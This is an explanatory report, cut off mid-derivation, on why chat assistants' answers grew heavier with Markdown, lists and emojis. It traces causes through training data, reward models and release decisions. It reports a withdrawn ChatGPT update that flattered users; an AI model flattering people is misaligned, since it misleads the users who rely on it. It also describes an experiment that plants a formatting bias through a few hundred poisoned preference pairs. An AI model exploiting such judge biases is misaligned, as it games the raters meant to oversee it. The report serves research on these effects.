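# The growth of Markdown, bullet lists and emojis in chat assistants' answers

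## What Markdown is and how an assistant learns to use it

Markdown is a plain-text notation for formatting. A # at the start of a line marks a heading, a pair of asterisks on either side of a word makes it bold, and a hyphen at the start of a line makes a list item. A program then turns these symbols into the formatting that readers see. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT commonly write in Markdown, often for questions that a sentence would answer, but they did not always do so. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train assistants, Lambert (2025) compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. The answer typical of an early model is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark room. The modern answer has a title, a goal, three numbered tips for tonight, three bullet points for every day, a rule of thumb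 and a closing note about seeing a clinician.

The second answer adds advice (morning light, a fixed wake time) and also arranges the text differently. Most of the difficulty in explaining how the change came about is in separating these two effects.

John Gruber, who covered Apple on the blog Daring Fireball, released Markdown in March 2004. He made it to solve a problem of his own (Anil Dash, 2026, *How Markdown Took Over the World*). The tool let web writers compose in readable plain text, which a program then translated into HTML, the code behind web pages (Gruber, 2004). Gruber put readability above every other goal, and wanted a document to be fit to publish as plain text, with its formatting symbols visible (Daring Fireball, *Markdown*). His main inspiration was plain-text email. GitHub, Stack Overflow, Reddit, Discord and Slack later adopted the notation (Freeburg, 2026, *The Last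 Fingerprint*).

Here is a short answer about a coffee stain, as a model might write it:

    ### Coffee stains ☕

    **Act fast**, before the stain dries.

    - Rinse the back of the cloth with **cold water**
    - Rub in a little dish soap
    - Wash the shirt as usual

An app that converts the symbols (this is rendering) shows the reader something like this:

> ### Coffee stains ☕
>
> **Act fast**, before the stain dries.
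>
> - Rinse the back of the cloth with **cold water**
> - Rub in a little dish soap
> - Wash the shirt as usual

And here is the same advice as prose:

> Before the stain dries, rinse the back of the cloth with cold water, rub in a little dish soap, and wash the shirt as usual.

The model produces only raw characters, and software it does not control determines whether readers see them as formatted text. Emojis need no conversion because they are ordinary characters.

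### When formatting helps, and when it inflates

Formatting inflation, the subject of this report, is a rise in formatting per answer that the reader's task does not call for. Many tasks do call for formatting. Gruber's own page, for example, gives the instructions for installing Markdown in Movable Type, a blogging program, as numbered steps that begin with copying a file into a particular folder. The numbers help readers find their place again after looking away to do a step. The same page explains the reasoning behind Markdown's design in ordinary paragraphs.

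A short factual answer has no parts to arrange, so a heading would only decorate it. In an example Lambert prints, the open model Tülu 3 405B is asked who was US president in 2006 and gives George W. Bush's name and dates of office in two plain sentences.

Lists do more harm to arguments, because they can drop words like "because" that show how the claims are connected. One example is the sentence "The council closed the bridge because inspectors found cracks, and it had put off repairs because a flood had emptied its budget." If this became four bullets reading "cracks", "flood", "budget shortfall" and "closure", a reader could no longer tell whether the flood caused the cracks or only delayed the repairs.

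Length and an enthusiastic tone (exclamation points, praise for the question) tend to rise along with formatting, and the three are easy to confuse. Lambert uses "chattiness" to cover growing length, heavy Markdown, emojis and bulleted lists. The word is a fair description of how such answers feel, but it is too coarse for tracing causes, because an assistant can write two thousand words without a single bullet or put three emojis in a ten-word reply. Length also affects how formatting is counted. If answers double in length and keep the same density of lists, the number of list items per answer doubles while the number per thousand words stays the same. Tone is separate from both length and formatting, though emojis are partly formatting and partly tone.

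### Where the habit can enter

Developers build an assistant in stages, and a taste for lists could get in at nearly any of them.

Training starts with an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, from which a base model learns to predict what comes next. How much Markdown that text contains has depended on tooling choices made mostly for other reasons. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reviews these choices. The makers of C4, an influential early web corpus, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a period, which removed nearly every heading. Meta deliberately deleted all Markdown markers because, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports, Markdown hurt a model trained mainly on web data.

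Then the direction reversed. Developers began converting PDFs with models that write out headings and lists by design, and the team behind *AICC* (2025), a corpus drawn from web pages, chose Markdown as its main output format for training language models. Freeburg cut several corpora into stretches of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) and counted the stretches with no headings, list markers or similar marks. In C4 the share was 89%. In a PDF-derived slice of a newer corpus, Dolma 3, it was 15%. (Most C4 documents are far too short to fill one stretch, so the first figure describes only its long ones.)

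The evidence doesn't really support the idea that more Markdown in the training data is enough to produce more Markdown in the output. Freeburg also gave base models passages from books with the chapter headings deleted and let them continue. At 31 places where a heading had stood, three of the four models never wrote one, and the smallest did so once. Most of those continuations had collapsed into repetition, which weakens the result, but a rerun of the two smallest models with random sampling produced fluent text and again almost no headings. Small models continuing old books are very different from a chatbot answering a question. Still, base models do not seem to add structure to plain prose unprompted, and Freeburg concludes that the risk lies in later training.

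Later training can also reduce formatting. For the earlier paper, Freeburg had the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays each. The base version produced 28 headings, bullets and similar features, and the tuned version produced 5. Freeburg attributes the base model's habit to Markdown-heavy sources such as GitHub and Stack Exchange. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that it removed Markdown markers from its web text, though code made up another 17% of the training mix and may have brought some in. Ten essays per version is a small sample, but the comparison does show that tuning doesn't always add formatting. Among finished assistants writing the same kind of essay, the rate ranged from zero for Llama 3.3 70B to about six features per thousand words for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This spread is probably due more to what each developer did after training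 the base model than to the web text they largely share.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the form of a reply from example answers. People wrote many of the early examples, but by 2024 models wrote most of Meta's. For each prompt, Meta's team typically sampled 10 to 30 answers from its latest model and kept the one that an automatic scorer rated highest. The team's own preferences also shaped the examples. In later rounds, it added instructions to steer the candidates' tone, style and formatting. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the team also noticed "excessive use of emojis or exclamation points" in its early data and wrote rules to filter or clean that data.

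The next stage of training uses preference pairs, in which a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. Meta took the two answers from different models, asked raters to grade how much better the chosen answer was on a four-level scale, and trained only on pairs where they called it "better" or "significantly better". These labels don't record why the rater chose an answer.

From many pairs, developers train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single score standing in for human approval. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

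$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and only their difference matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Suppose A is the coffee-stain answer as a list, B is the prose version, and the reward model gives them 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula puts A's chance of winning at 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training works in reverse, from raters' choices to scores. If raters picked the list in 73 of every 100 such pairs, the scores would settle about one point apart. Since the two answers contain the same advice, that entire gap is format bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer for its formatting when the content is the same.

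Preference training then adjusts the assistant, which is called the policy at this stage. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. Preference training can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Raters in the example preferred the list 73% of the time, but the reward model gives the list an extra point every time, so the policy scores higher by always writing lists. Developers usually penalize the policy for moving too far from its starting point, which limits the effect but doesn't remove its cause.

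Lambert compares how two versions of Tülu 3 70B answer the prompt "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model answers in four paragraphs of prose. After DPO, it gives two introductory paragraphs followed by thirteen list items in three groups, each item with a bold label. The second answer contains similar information but is longer, even though the developers used a version of DPO that controls for length. One prompt can't show how often this happens, but both versions share a base model, so a change in the web text used for training can't explain the difference.

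Raters may want lists, or they may want thorough answers that happen to contain lists. The labels look the same in both cases, and training on them can make lists more common either way. Lambert suggests something like the second explanation for length, since longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people judging quickly, and counts formatting habits among the biases that preference data can pass on to a model.

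Training yields several candidate versions, and the developer chooses which one to release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. It runs automated tests and safety checks, has staff experts try the model, and gives it to a small share of users while tracking thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. An April 2025 update did well in the automated tests and the user trial, and OpenAI released it even though some experts thought it felt slightly off. The company then had to withdraw it because it flattered users. A formatting habit that users like at first sight could pass the same checks. Developers can also put other abilities ahead of style. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, passed over the versions that scored highest on chat benchmarks judged by a model and released one that was stronger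 in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

Developers can still change how a released model behaves through its system prompt, the instructions they place before the conversation and that the model processes with every message. During the April episode, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery. Fully returning to the older model took about another day. Instructions can also change a model's default formatting, at least in short tests. When Freeburg added a request for flowing prose without Markdown to the essay prompt, eleven of twelve models used no formatting features and the twelfth kept a few.

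Display comes last. The app renders the symbols, or it doesn't, and the reader gets a tidy page or a scatter of asterisks.

### Four candidate causes

That leaves four explanations for formatting inflation, and more than one can be true. The first is that raters, whether people or the models developers now often use in their place, choose formatted answers, and training amplifies this preference. If so, a judge should still favor a list over prose that says the same thing. Another explanation is rendering. Chat apps turn the symbols into formatting that is pleasant to skim, so it looks like an improvement with no downside to anyone judging answers there. Formatting should then be less appealing where the raw symbols are shown.

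If benchmark incentives are the cause, developers adopted this formatting because it helped their models rank well. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by users' votes between two anonymous answers, so a company that wants a higher rank has reason to release whatever wins votes. The Arena's operators have since added a correction for length and formatting, which should lower the rank of any model that placed well because of its style. The remaining possible explanation is that developers deliberately chose this style and specified it through example answers, rules and system prompts. In that case, there should be written evidence of the decision, and formatting should change when the instructions do.

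## ChatGPT's formatting from version to version

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would use more emojis. Eight weeks later it announced fewer emojis and fewer layers of Markdown. Both statements appear in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running page with a short entry for each update, and neither includes a figure for the size of the change. People outside the company have counted emojis, headings and lists, but their counts are hard to tie to any one update because they used different prompts, in different months, and often studied other companies' models.

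The timing of the increase in ChatGPT's formatting can help explain its cause. If ChatGPT started using many more headings after a single update, the cause is probably something OpenAI changed for that update. A slow rise over many updates would fit better with a steady pressure, such as users' votes pushing each new version slightly further in the same direction. A rise followed by a fall would suggest that someone at OpenAI noticed and stepped in.

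### Emojis in chats that people shared

The largest count comes from The Washington Post, which in 2025 analysed 328,744 ChatGPT messages, dated June 2024 to July 2025, from chats that users had made public. According to *How to detect text which has been written by ChatGPT*, an article from the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, 70% of the messages contained an emoji and about a third contained the check mark ✅, which is nearly half of those with any emoji. A check mark usually goes at the front of a line in place of a bullet, so a good part of this emoji use is probably layout rather than an expression of mood.

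The 70 percent figure comes from chats that people chose to share, and they don't choose at random. Someone might publish a study plan for classmates, a marketing draft or a funny exchange. Hardly anyone publishes a unit conversion, which is less likely to contain an emoji. When OpenAI announced the January increase, it also said the change might be stronger for people who used emojis themselves. If those people also share more chats, the sample overstates how many emojis everyone else saw.

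Changes in which chats people share can also distort comparisons between months. Suppose emojis appear in 90% of marketing drafts and 40% of coding answers, and the model never changes. If marketing drafts grow from a fifth of shared chats to half, and coding answers make up the rest, the overall share with an emoji rises from 50% to 65%. Longer answers would also raise the share, because they have more places for an emoji. If each paragraph has a 10% chance of containing one, the chance of at least one emoji is 41% in a five-paragraph answer and 65% in a ten-paragraph answer.

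A single figure for fourteen months also can't show whether emoji use rose after the January update or fell after the March one. The Post did track some habits over time. RTÉ reports that "delve", an early giveaway of ChatGPT's writing, was in decline, while informal contractions, em dashes and the phrase "not just X, but Y" were becoming more common. But these figures cover emojis, words and punctuation, so they don't show how often ChatGPT used headings, bold text and lists.

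### The same prompts for every model

Giving every model the same prompts avoids the problem of a shifting sample. Freeburg's essay test, described earlier, included four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, formatted its essays more heavily than any other model in the test. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, used no formatting.

Freeburg's comparison is weak evidence about everyday answers. The prompt asked for a 1,000-word essay, and people normally write essays in paragraphs, so a model could write every essay in plain prose and still use three headings to answer a question about hiccups. Freeburg also used the models through their APIs, the direct connections that programmers use, without a system prompt, whereas ChatGPT's users get a model that has been given instructions by OpenAI. The comparison also skips about eleven months,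 including GPT-5 and several other releases, so it can't show when the formatting went away.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on 279 open-ended questions, with at least 30 answers from each model to each question. They first removed any request for a particular style or layout, such as bullet points, so that the answers would show each model's default formatting.

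They measured how much answers differ, not how much formatting each contains. For every trait, they calculated the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same question ($D_{\text{intra}}$), between answers from different models to the same question ($D_{\text{inter}}$), and between pairs drawn at random from the whole collection ($D_{\text{random}}$). They then combined the three into a similarity score:

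$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

A score of 1 means that two different models' answers to the same question are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than random pairs of answers.

For headings, the three distances were 0.08, 0.40 and 0.51, which gives a score of about 0.24. The distances are probably the share of pairs in which only one answer has a heading. If so, a model that uses a heading for a question nearly always does so again when asked a second time, while two different models disagree about 40% of the time. Roughly half of all the answers would also have headings, since random pairs disagree half the time only when about half the answers have the feature.

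The score was 0.36 for bold and other emphasis and 0.70 for lists. For overall meaning, measured by comparing numerical summaries of whole answers, it was 0.91. Models therefore gave broadly similar answers but differed much more in whether they used headings. They were more alike in their use of lists, possibly because raters everywhere like lists or because many of these questions ask for several ideas. The large differences in headings are harder to explain by a pressure on all developers alike, and they suggest choices that each developer made in training.

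Qiu and colleagues also found that, in the two training pipelines they examined, a model's own conventions emerged during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then strengthened some and weakened others. This fits with the evidence from Llama and Tülu that later training can increase or reduce formatting. It also makes the example answers used in fine-tuning a more plausible source of a model's formatting habits.

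Readers notice differences in formatting. Eight people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in form, and their ratings correlated more strongly with whether the two answers matched in their use of lists (0.59) than with length (0.41) or headings (0.39). The researchers had edited some pairs to vary the form while keeping the content, which probably made the layout more noticeable than in an ordinary chat.

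The same study followed five families of open models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite) from 2024 to 2026, taking one model per family per year. The models became more consistent with themselves but did not generally become more like one another. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 traits, and it grew on 14 of them. Most of the traits have nothing to do with Markdown, but the result counts against the idea that all assistants are settling into one identical style. It doesn't show whether headings became more common, because the distance between two models can grow when one adds headings or when the other drops them. It also doesn't show how ChatGPT's formatting changed, since the only OpenAI model in the comparison is GPT-5.4 Nano.

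These counts don't form a consistent series across ChatGPT versions. To build one, a researcher would need to ask dated versions of the model the same everyday questions, several times each, with the same system prompt, and save the raw text before any app renders it. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of answers with a heading would require around 1,600 independent answers from each version, while ten essays could reveal only a very large change.

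The hardest part of tracking ChatGPT's formatting is matching answers to dated versions. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March 2025, it gave programmers the new version as chatgpt-4o-latest, a label that moves to the newest version, and said that a version with a fixed date would follow. Anyone who saved answers under the moving label would need to know the day they were written to identify the version. OpenAI then removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so nobody can put new questions to the January 2025 app. Stored answers from Chatbot Arena could fill some of the gap, although its users choose their own prompts and the mix may change from month to month.

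The data on punctuation come closer to a series across versions. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, a report for the marketing firm Graphite, tracked em dashes and stock phrases across successive GPT models. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes at a rate 88% below that of human writing from before ChatGPT. In Freeburg's test, GPT-4.1 had produced 10.6 em dashes per thousand words, more than three times the average in a small sample of published essays. The two comparisons use different human texts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the reversal is too large for that to explain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said publicly that the company adjusted the em dash rate in response to user preferences. A developer can evidently reduce a single habit once it becomes notorious, without necessarily reducing others. Druck found that Astra explains what things are *not* at twelve times the rate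 of human writers.

### Recognising a model by its Markdown alone

Some assistants formatted their answers more heavily than others in 2024. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell which model had written a text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained the classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000. It identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

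Then they removed the words. They kept bold and italic text, headings, numbered lists, bullets and code blocks, and replaced all other text with "xxx". The coffee-stain answer from the start of this report would come out roughly like this:

    ### xxx
    **xxx** xxx
    - xxx **xxx**
    - xxx
    - xxx

A classifier still picked the right model 73.1% of the time from skeletons like this one. The researchers repeated the test on the tuned and base forms of four small open models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). They also ran the reverse test, keeping the words and deleting the Markdown and punctuation.

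| Models compared | Guessing | Full text | Words only | Markdown only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat models | 20% | 97.1% | 95.1% | 73.1% |
| Four small open models, tuned | 25% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 77.7% |
| The same four as base models | 25% | 87.3% | 75.4% | 38.5% |

The classifier can often identify a model from its Markdown alone, but it hardly depends on Markdown, because word choice works nearly as well.

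Some of the drop from 77.7% to 38.5% must come from the different tasks the models were given, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that formatting habits come from later training. The tuned models were answering chat prompts, while the base models were continuing passages from web pages, which give much less occasion for a numbered list. Sun and colleagues suggest that base models are hard to tell apart by formatting because they tend to write plain text. But Freeburg's base version of Llama, given an essay prompt, used more Markdown than the tuned version, so a base model's formatting seems to depend heavily on what it is continuing. The test supports the conclusion that tuned models have distinct formatting habits, but it can't establish how much of each habit was there before tuning.

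In the counts behind the accuracy figures, many of Claude's answers contained no bold text or headings, and the other four models used them more often. GPT-4o tended to bold the main point of each numbered item and add headings as titles, while Claude used plain numbers and bullets. Both were leading assistants answering the same prompts, so a capable assistant in 2024 didn't have to use heavy Markdown, and it's hard to argue that the questions themselves demanded it.

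High classifier accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the models format heavily. A classifier could perfectly separate two models if one put exactly one bold phrase in every answer and the other put exactly two, even though neither would be using much formatting. The test also used only one version of GPT-4o, so it shows a difference between companies at one moment rather than a change over time.

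Another experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests how one company's style could spread to others, since a model trained on another model's answers picks up its manner of writing. They trained two different base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same set of dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two models' text apart 96.5% of the time before this training but only 59.8% of the time afterwards, where guessing gives 50%. They also trained two copies of one base model, Qwen, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

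They also trained a classifier without any examples from Grok-2 and then used it to label Grok-2's answers. It assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that xAI, Grok's developer, trained on ChatGPT's output, and the classifier used the full text, not only Markdown. But it does mean that formatting can become common without each developer's raters asking for it. If one popular assistant writes in bold-labelled lists and other developers train on its answers, their models will learn to write those lists too.

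### GPT-4o from August 2024 to April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model in this period, and OpenAI changed it several times without changing its name. On August 12, 2024, OpenAI announced a version that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer", according to its experiments and feedback. The company said it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem.

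That admission is probably more useful for explaining formatting than anything OpenAI later wrote about emojis. The company released a version because people liked it, before it could say precisely what they liked. The entry doesn't mention formatting, and the new version may have had no more of it than the old one. But choosing versions this way could increase headings and lists without anyone at OpenAI deciding to add them. In the next update to address style, in November 2024, OpenAI promised writing that was more natural and better tailored for "relevance and readability", which could mean adding headings or removing them.

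The January 29, 2025 entry listed "Increased emoji usage", followed by an upward arrow emoji, as an improvement alongside more recent knowledge, better understanding of images and stronger mathematics. OpenAI described GPT-4o as "a bit more enthusiastic" with emojis and asked users for their opinion.

OpenAI may have deliberately made the model use more emojis, by choosing example answers that contained them or by rewarding them in training. Or the increase may have been a side effect of training that the company noticed during testing and decided to present as a feature. In both cases, OpenAI knew about the increase when it released the model.

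The direction changed on March 27, when OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o was now slightly more concise, with "fewer markdown hierarchies and emojis", and that its answers were therefore easier to read and less cluttered. It listed this among "fuzzy" improvements and said it was curious whether users would agree. OpenAI also promised in the same entry that the model would be better at producing a format when someone asked for it. A model can do that well and still add unrequested formatting, such as headings on a two-line answer.

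Within two months, OpenAI went from advertising emojis as an improvement to treating them as clutter. This is good evidence that OpenAI had come to see default formatting as something to manage, and that users did not always approve of more of it. It is weak evidence of how much the answers changed, because "fewer" could mean half as many or 5% fewer.

In July 2025 the language blog Ace Linguist (2025) was still remarking on ChatGPT's tendency to use lists, sometimes with an emoji before each header. It also described a reply that opened with a crying emoji and continued in clipped, solemn sentences, which the blogger found weird and a little uncanny. Removing the lists would not have fixed this clash of tone. One blogger's impression can't show how common either problem was, but OpenAI evidently still saw room for improvement in May 2026, when it promised fewer "bullet-heavy responses" from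 a later model.

OpenAI released the next GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025. The company said the update improved how the model saved memories and solved scientific problems, and that "subtle changes" to its replies made it more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had reverted the update because the model was overly agreeable. The update had passed an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.

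The episode is evidence about flattery, which a model can produce in plain prose. Neither April entry mentions headings, lists or emojis, so it is unclear from them whether the withdrawn version used more emojis than the March one. Going back one update should also have restored the March version's formatting.

A thumbs-up, like a rater's choice between two answers, applies to the whole reply, so choosing versions of ChatGPT by approval can make headings more common just because they accompany good advice. Breeders call this a correlated response, in which selecting for one trait also increases another that tends to accompany it.

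Votes between two versions can badly mislead a company about which formatting users prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, a new version that wins 55% of its comparisons with the old one leads by about 0.2 points in score. It might have gained all 0.2 from better advice, with users indifferent to its extra emojis. Or it might have gained 0.3 from better advice and lost 0.1 because the emojis annoyed users. It wins 55% either way, so a company that releases the winner will ship more emojis even if its users would rather have fewer.

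In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The company had intended the new version to improve the length of answers, but its monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the new length caused the flags or something else in the update did, and an A/B test of the whole update couldn't have separated the two. To learn what formatting contributes, a developer has to compare answers with the same advice and tone, with and without headings.

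## An experiment that planted a taste for bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, to measure how it affected a judge's choice. They also planted a preference for formatting in a reward model, then trained assistants on that model's scores. A revised version of the 2024 preprint appeared at the ACL conference in July 2025.

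The main judge was GPT-4 Turbo, and the assistants were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. These models are old by now, so the win rates are a poor guide to today's judges. The experiment is still useful because it traces one preference from the labels to the reward model to the assistant's answers.

### The same answer with and without formatting

Zhang and colleagues took prompts from Chatbot Arena and had seven small open models answer them. For each pattern, such as bold text, they selected answers that contained it and made a copy of each without it, which gave 200 pairs per pattern. A judge without format bias should choose the formatted version about half the time, with a tie counting as half a win.

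| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

GPT-4 Turbo is a general language model acting as a judge, and the other three are reward models. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 80% of pairs, called 19% ties and chose the plain version in 1%. Its figure for lists is less certain. The detailed results are 44.5% wins, 53% ties and 2.5% losses. Counting each tie as half a win, that comes to 71%, not the published 75.75%, so one of the published numbers must be wrong. Either way, it rarely preferred the version without the list and called more than half the pairs ties.

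The reward models differed on everything except bold text. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately, showed no preference either way on lists. FsfairX heavily penalized emojis, which fits its preference data, where emojis were slightly rarer in preferred answers (0.49%) than in rejected ones (0.61%). An assistant trained on FsfairX's scores would probably use more bold text and fewer emojis. A general preference for formatting among reward models therefore doesn't explain why all these habits spread together.

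OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained on data meant to correct several other biases. Its preference for bold weakened, but its preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%.

These win rates show how often the formatted twin scored higher, but not by how much. A reward model that always added only a thousandth of a point for bold text would score 100% on this test. With only 200 pairs, each figure also has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points.

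Some of GPT-4's verdicts are hard to defend. When two models put a headline about a Banksy exhibit in the same correct category, "Arts & Culture", GPT-4 preferred the answer in bold. In another case, it compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow and picked the more rigorous one, but switched after the researchers added bold text to the other. They print two such reversals and give no rate, so it's unclear how often formatting outweighs a real difference in quality.

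### Five hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that GPT-4 had labelled. They had removed answers containing the patterns under study. To plant a preference, they added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the plain version. They then trained a reward model on the mixture and ran the test described above.

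| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Approximate number | Bold win rate | List win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66% | 74% |
| 0.7% | 500 | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.4% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |

(Each row adds pairs of one kind only, so the bold and list columns come from different reward models.)

About 500 pairs were enough to turn a reward model that was nearly indifferent to lists into one that chose them more than three times out of four. Most of that change came from the first 100 pairs. The preference for bold grew slowly at first, then jumped between 250 and 500 pairs. The researchers report a single figure for each mixture, so the exact shape of either curve may not mean much.

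The planted pairs were only 0.7% of the data, but that figure is a bit misleading because they were the reward model's only evidence about bold text. The other pairs contained none. The planted pairs also agreed with one another perfectly, and because the two answers in each planted pair had the same words, the reward model could only learn to tell them apart by scoring the formatting.

Ordinary preference data is much messier. In RLHFlow, a collection of 700,000 pairs, 2.40% of preferred answers and 1.74% of rejected ones contain bold text. Many of those pairs therefore count against bold, and in the others the preferred answer may simply have been better. The experiment shows that a reward model can pick up a strong preference from very few examples, but a few hundred careless labels might not have the same effect in a company's full dataset, where thousands of other examples might contradict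 them.

### From the reward model to the assistant

The next step was to train assistants on the planted reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods:

- In offline DPO, the starting model writes five answers to every prompt, the reward model picks out the best and worst, and the assistant trains on that fixed set of pairs.
- Iterative DPO splits the prompts into three rounds, and the newly trained assistant writes the answers for the next round.
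- In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the assistant writes answers, receives their scores and adjusts itself in small steps throughout training.

The experiment started from a Llama 3 model that had only had supervised fine-tuning and almost never used bold text. It used the reward model with both preferences planted (0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs). The table gives the share of answers with each pattern, and the last column gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

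| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with a list | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 26.96% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

All three methods increased the use of both bold text and lists, and the two that kept collecting new answers during training increased bold far more, probably because a reward model can only reinforce what the assistant already writes. If 0.37% of answers contain bold text, only about 1.8% of prompts will have a bold answer among five independent attempts, so the assistant can learn nothing about bold from nearly all the pairs. Once the share reaches 4.2%, about 19% of prompts will have one. Iterative DPO benefits from this increase because it collects new answers as the model changes, while offline DPO uses only answers from the starting model.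 After its first round, which used a third of the prompts, iterative DPO had already reached about the same level of formatting as offline DPO reached using all of them.

The win rates rose along with the formatting. AlpacaEval's correction removes the advantage of length but not of bold text, which the GPT-4 Turbo judge strongly favored in the twin test, so some of the improvement could come from the formatting. The assistants may also have become more helpful, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed much less, rising from 76.9% to 80.5% for iterative DPO and falling to 73.6% for PPO.

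Zhang and colleagues also found heavy formatting in two assistants that nobody had set out to train for it. Other teams had trained both from the same starting model, using reward models built from larger, ordinary preference datasets. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, compared with 26.9% for the assistant trained using the reward model with the planted preference. The one trained with PPO used bold in only 7.85% but wrote lists in 57.4%. Because the formatting was unintended, this is probably the most important result for explaining commercial assistants.

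In a separate run the researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's finished assistant, which already used plenty of bold text and lists. Offline DPO increased the use of both with all four reward models they tried, including the one without planted pairs. Formatting also increased when they did no training and only used a reward model to pick the best of many answers. With both preferences planted, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew.

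An assistant can also pick up the particular preferences of the reward model used to train it. Another team had trained Google's Gemma 2 9B further on ArmoRM's scores. The share of answers with bold text rose from 86.9% to 90.9%, while the share with lists fell from 79.4% to 76.3% and the share with exclamation marks fell from 50% to 31%. In the twin test, ArmoRM had strongly favored bold text, shown little preference either way on lists and given lower scores to answers with exclamation marks.

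Bold text appears in about 3% of UltraFeedback's preferred answers, but finished assistants use it much more often. On prompts from the same dataset, it appears in 39% of answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, 80% from Gemma 2 9B and 97% from one further-trained version of Gemma. All these figures count answers containing any bold text. But Meta and Google trained on their own preference data, and other models wrote UltraFeedback's answers, so the gap doesn't measure how much training amplifies a bias. The before-and-after figures in the table are better evidence of that.

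### Why a small bonus grows

A little mathematics shows how much training can strengthen a weak preference. Let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi(y|x)$ be the same probability after training. Training aims for high reward $r(x,y)$, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

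The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the model hasn't changed, and $\beta$ sets how much a change costs. Now define a new distribution that takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by $\exp(r/\beta)$:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

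$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't affect the first term. The divergence in the second term can't be negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

Suppose now that formatted and plain answers are equally good, and the reward model adds a bonus $b$ for formatting. Everything else cancels when we divide the probability of a formatted answer by that of a plain one:

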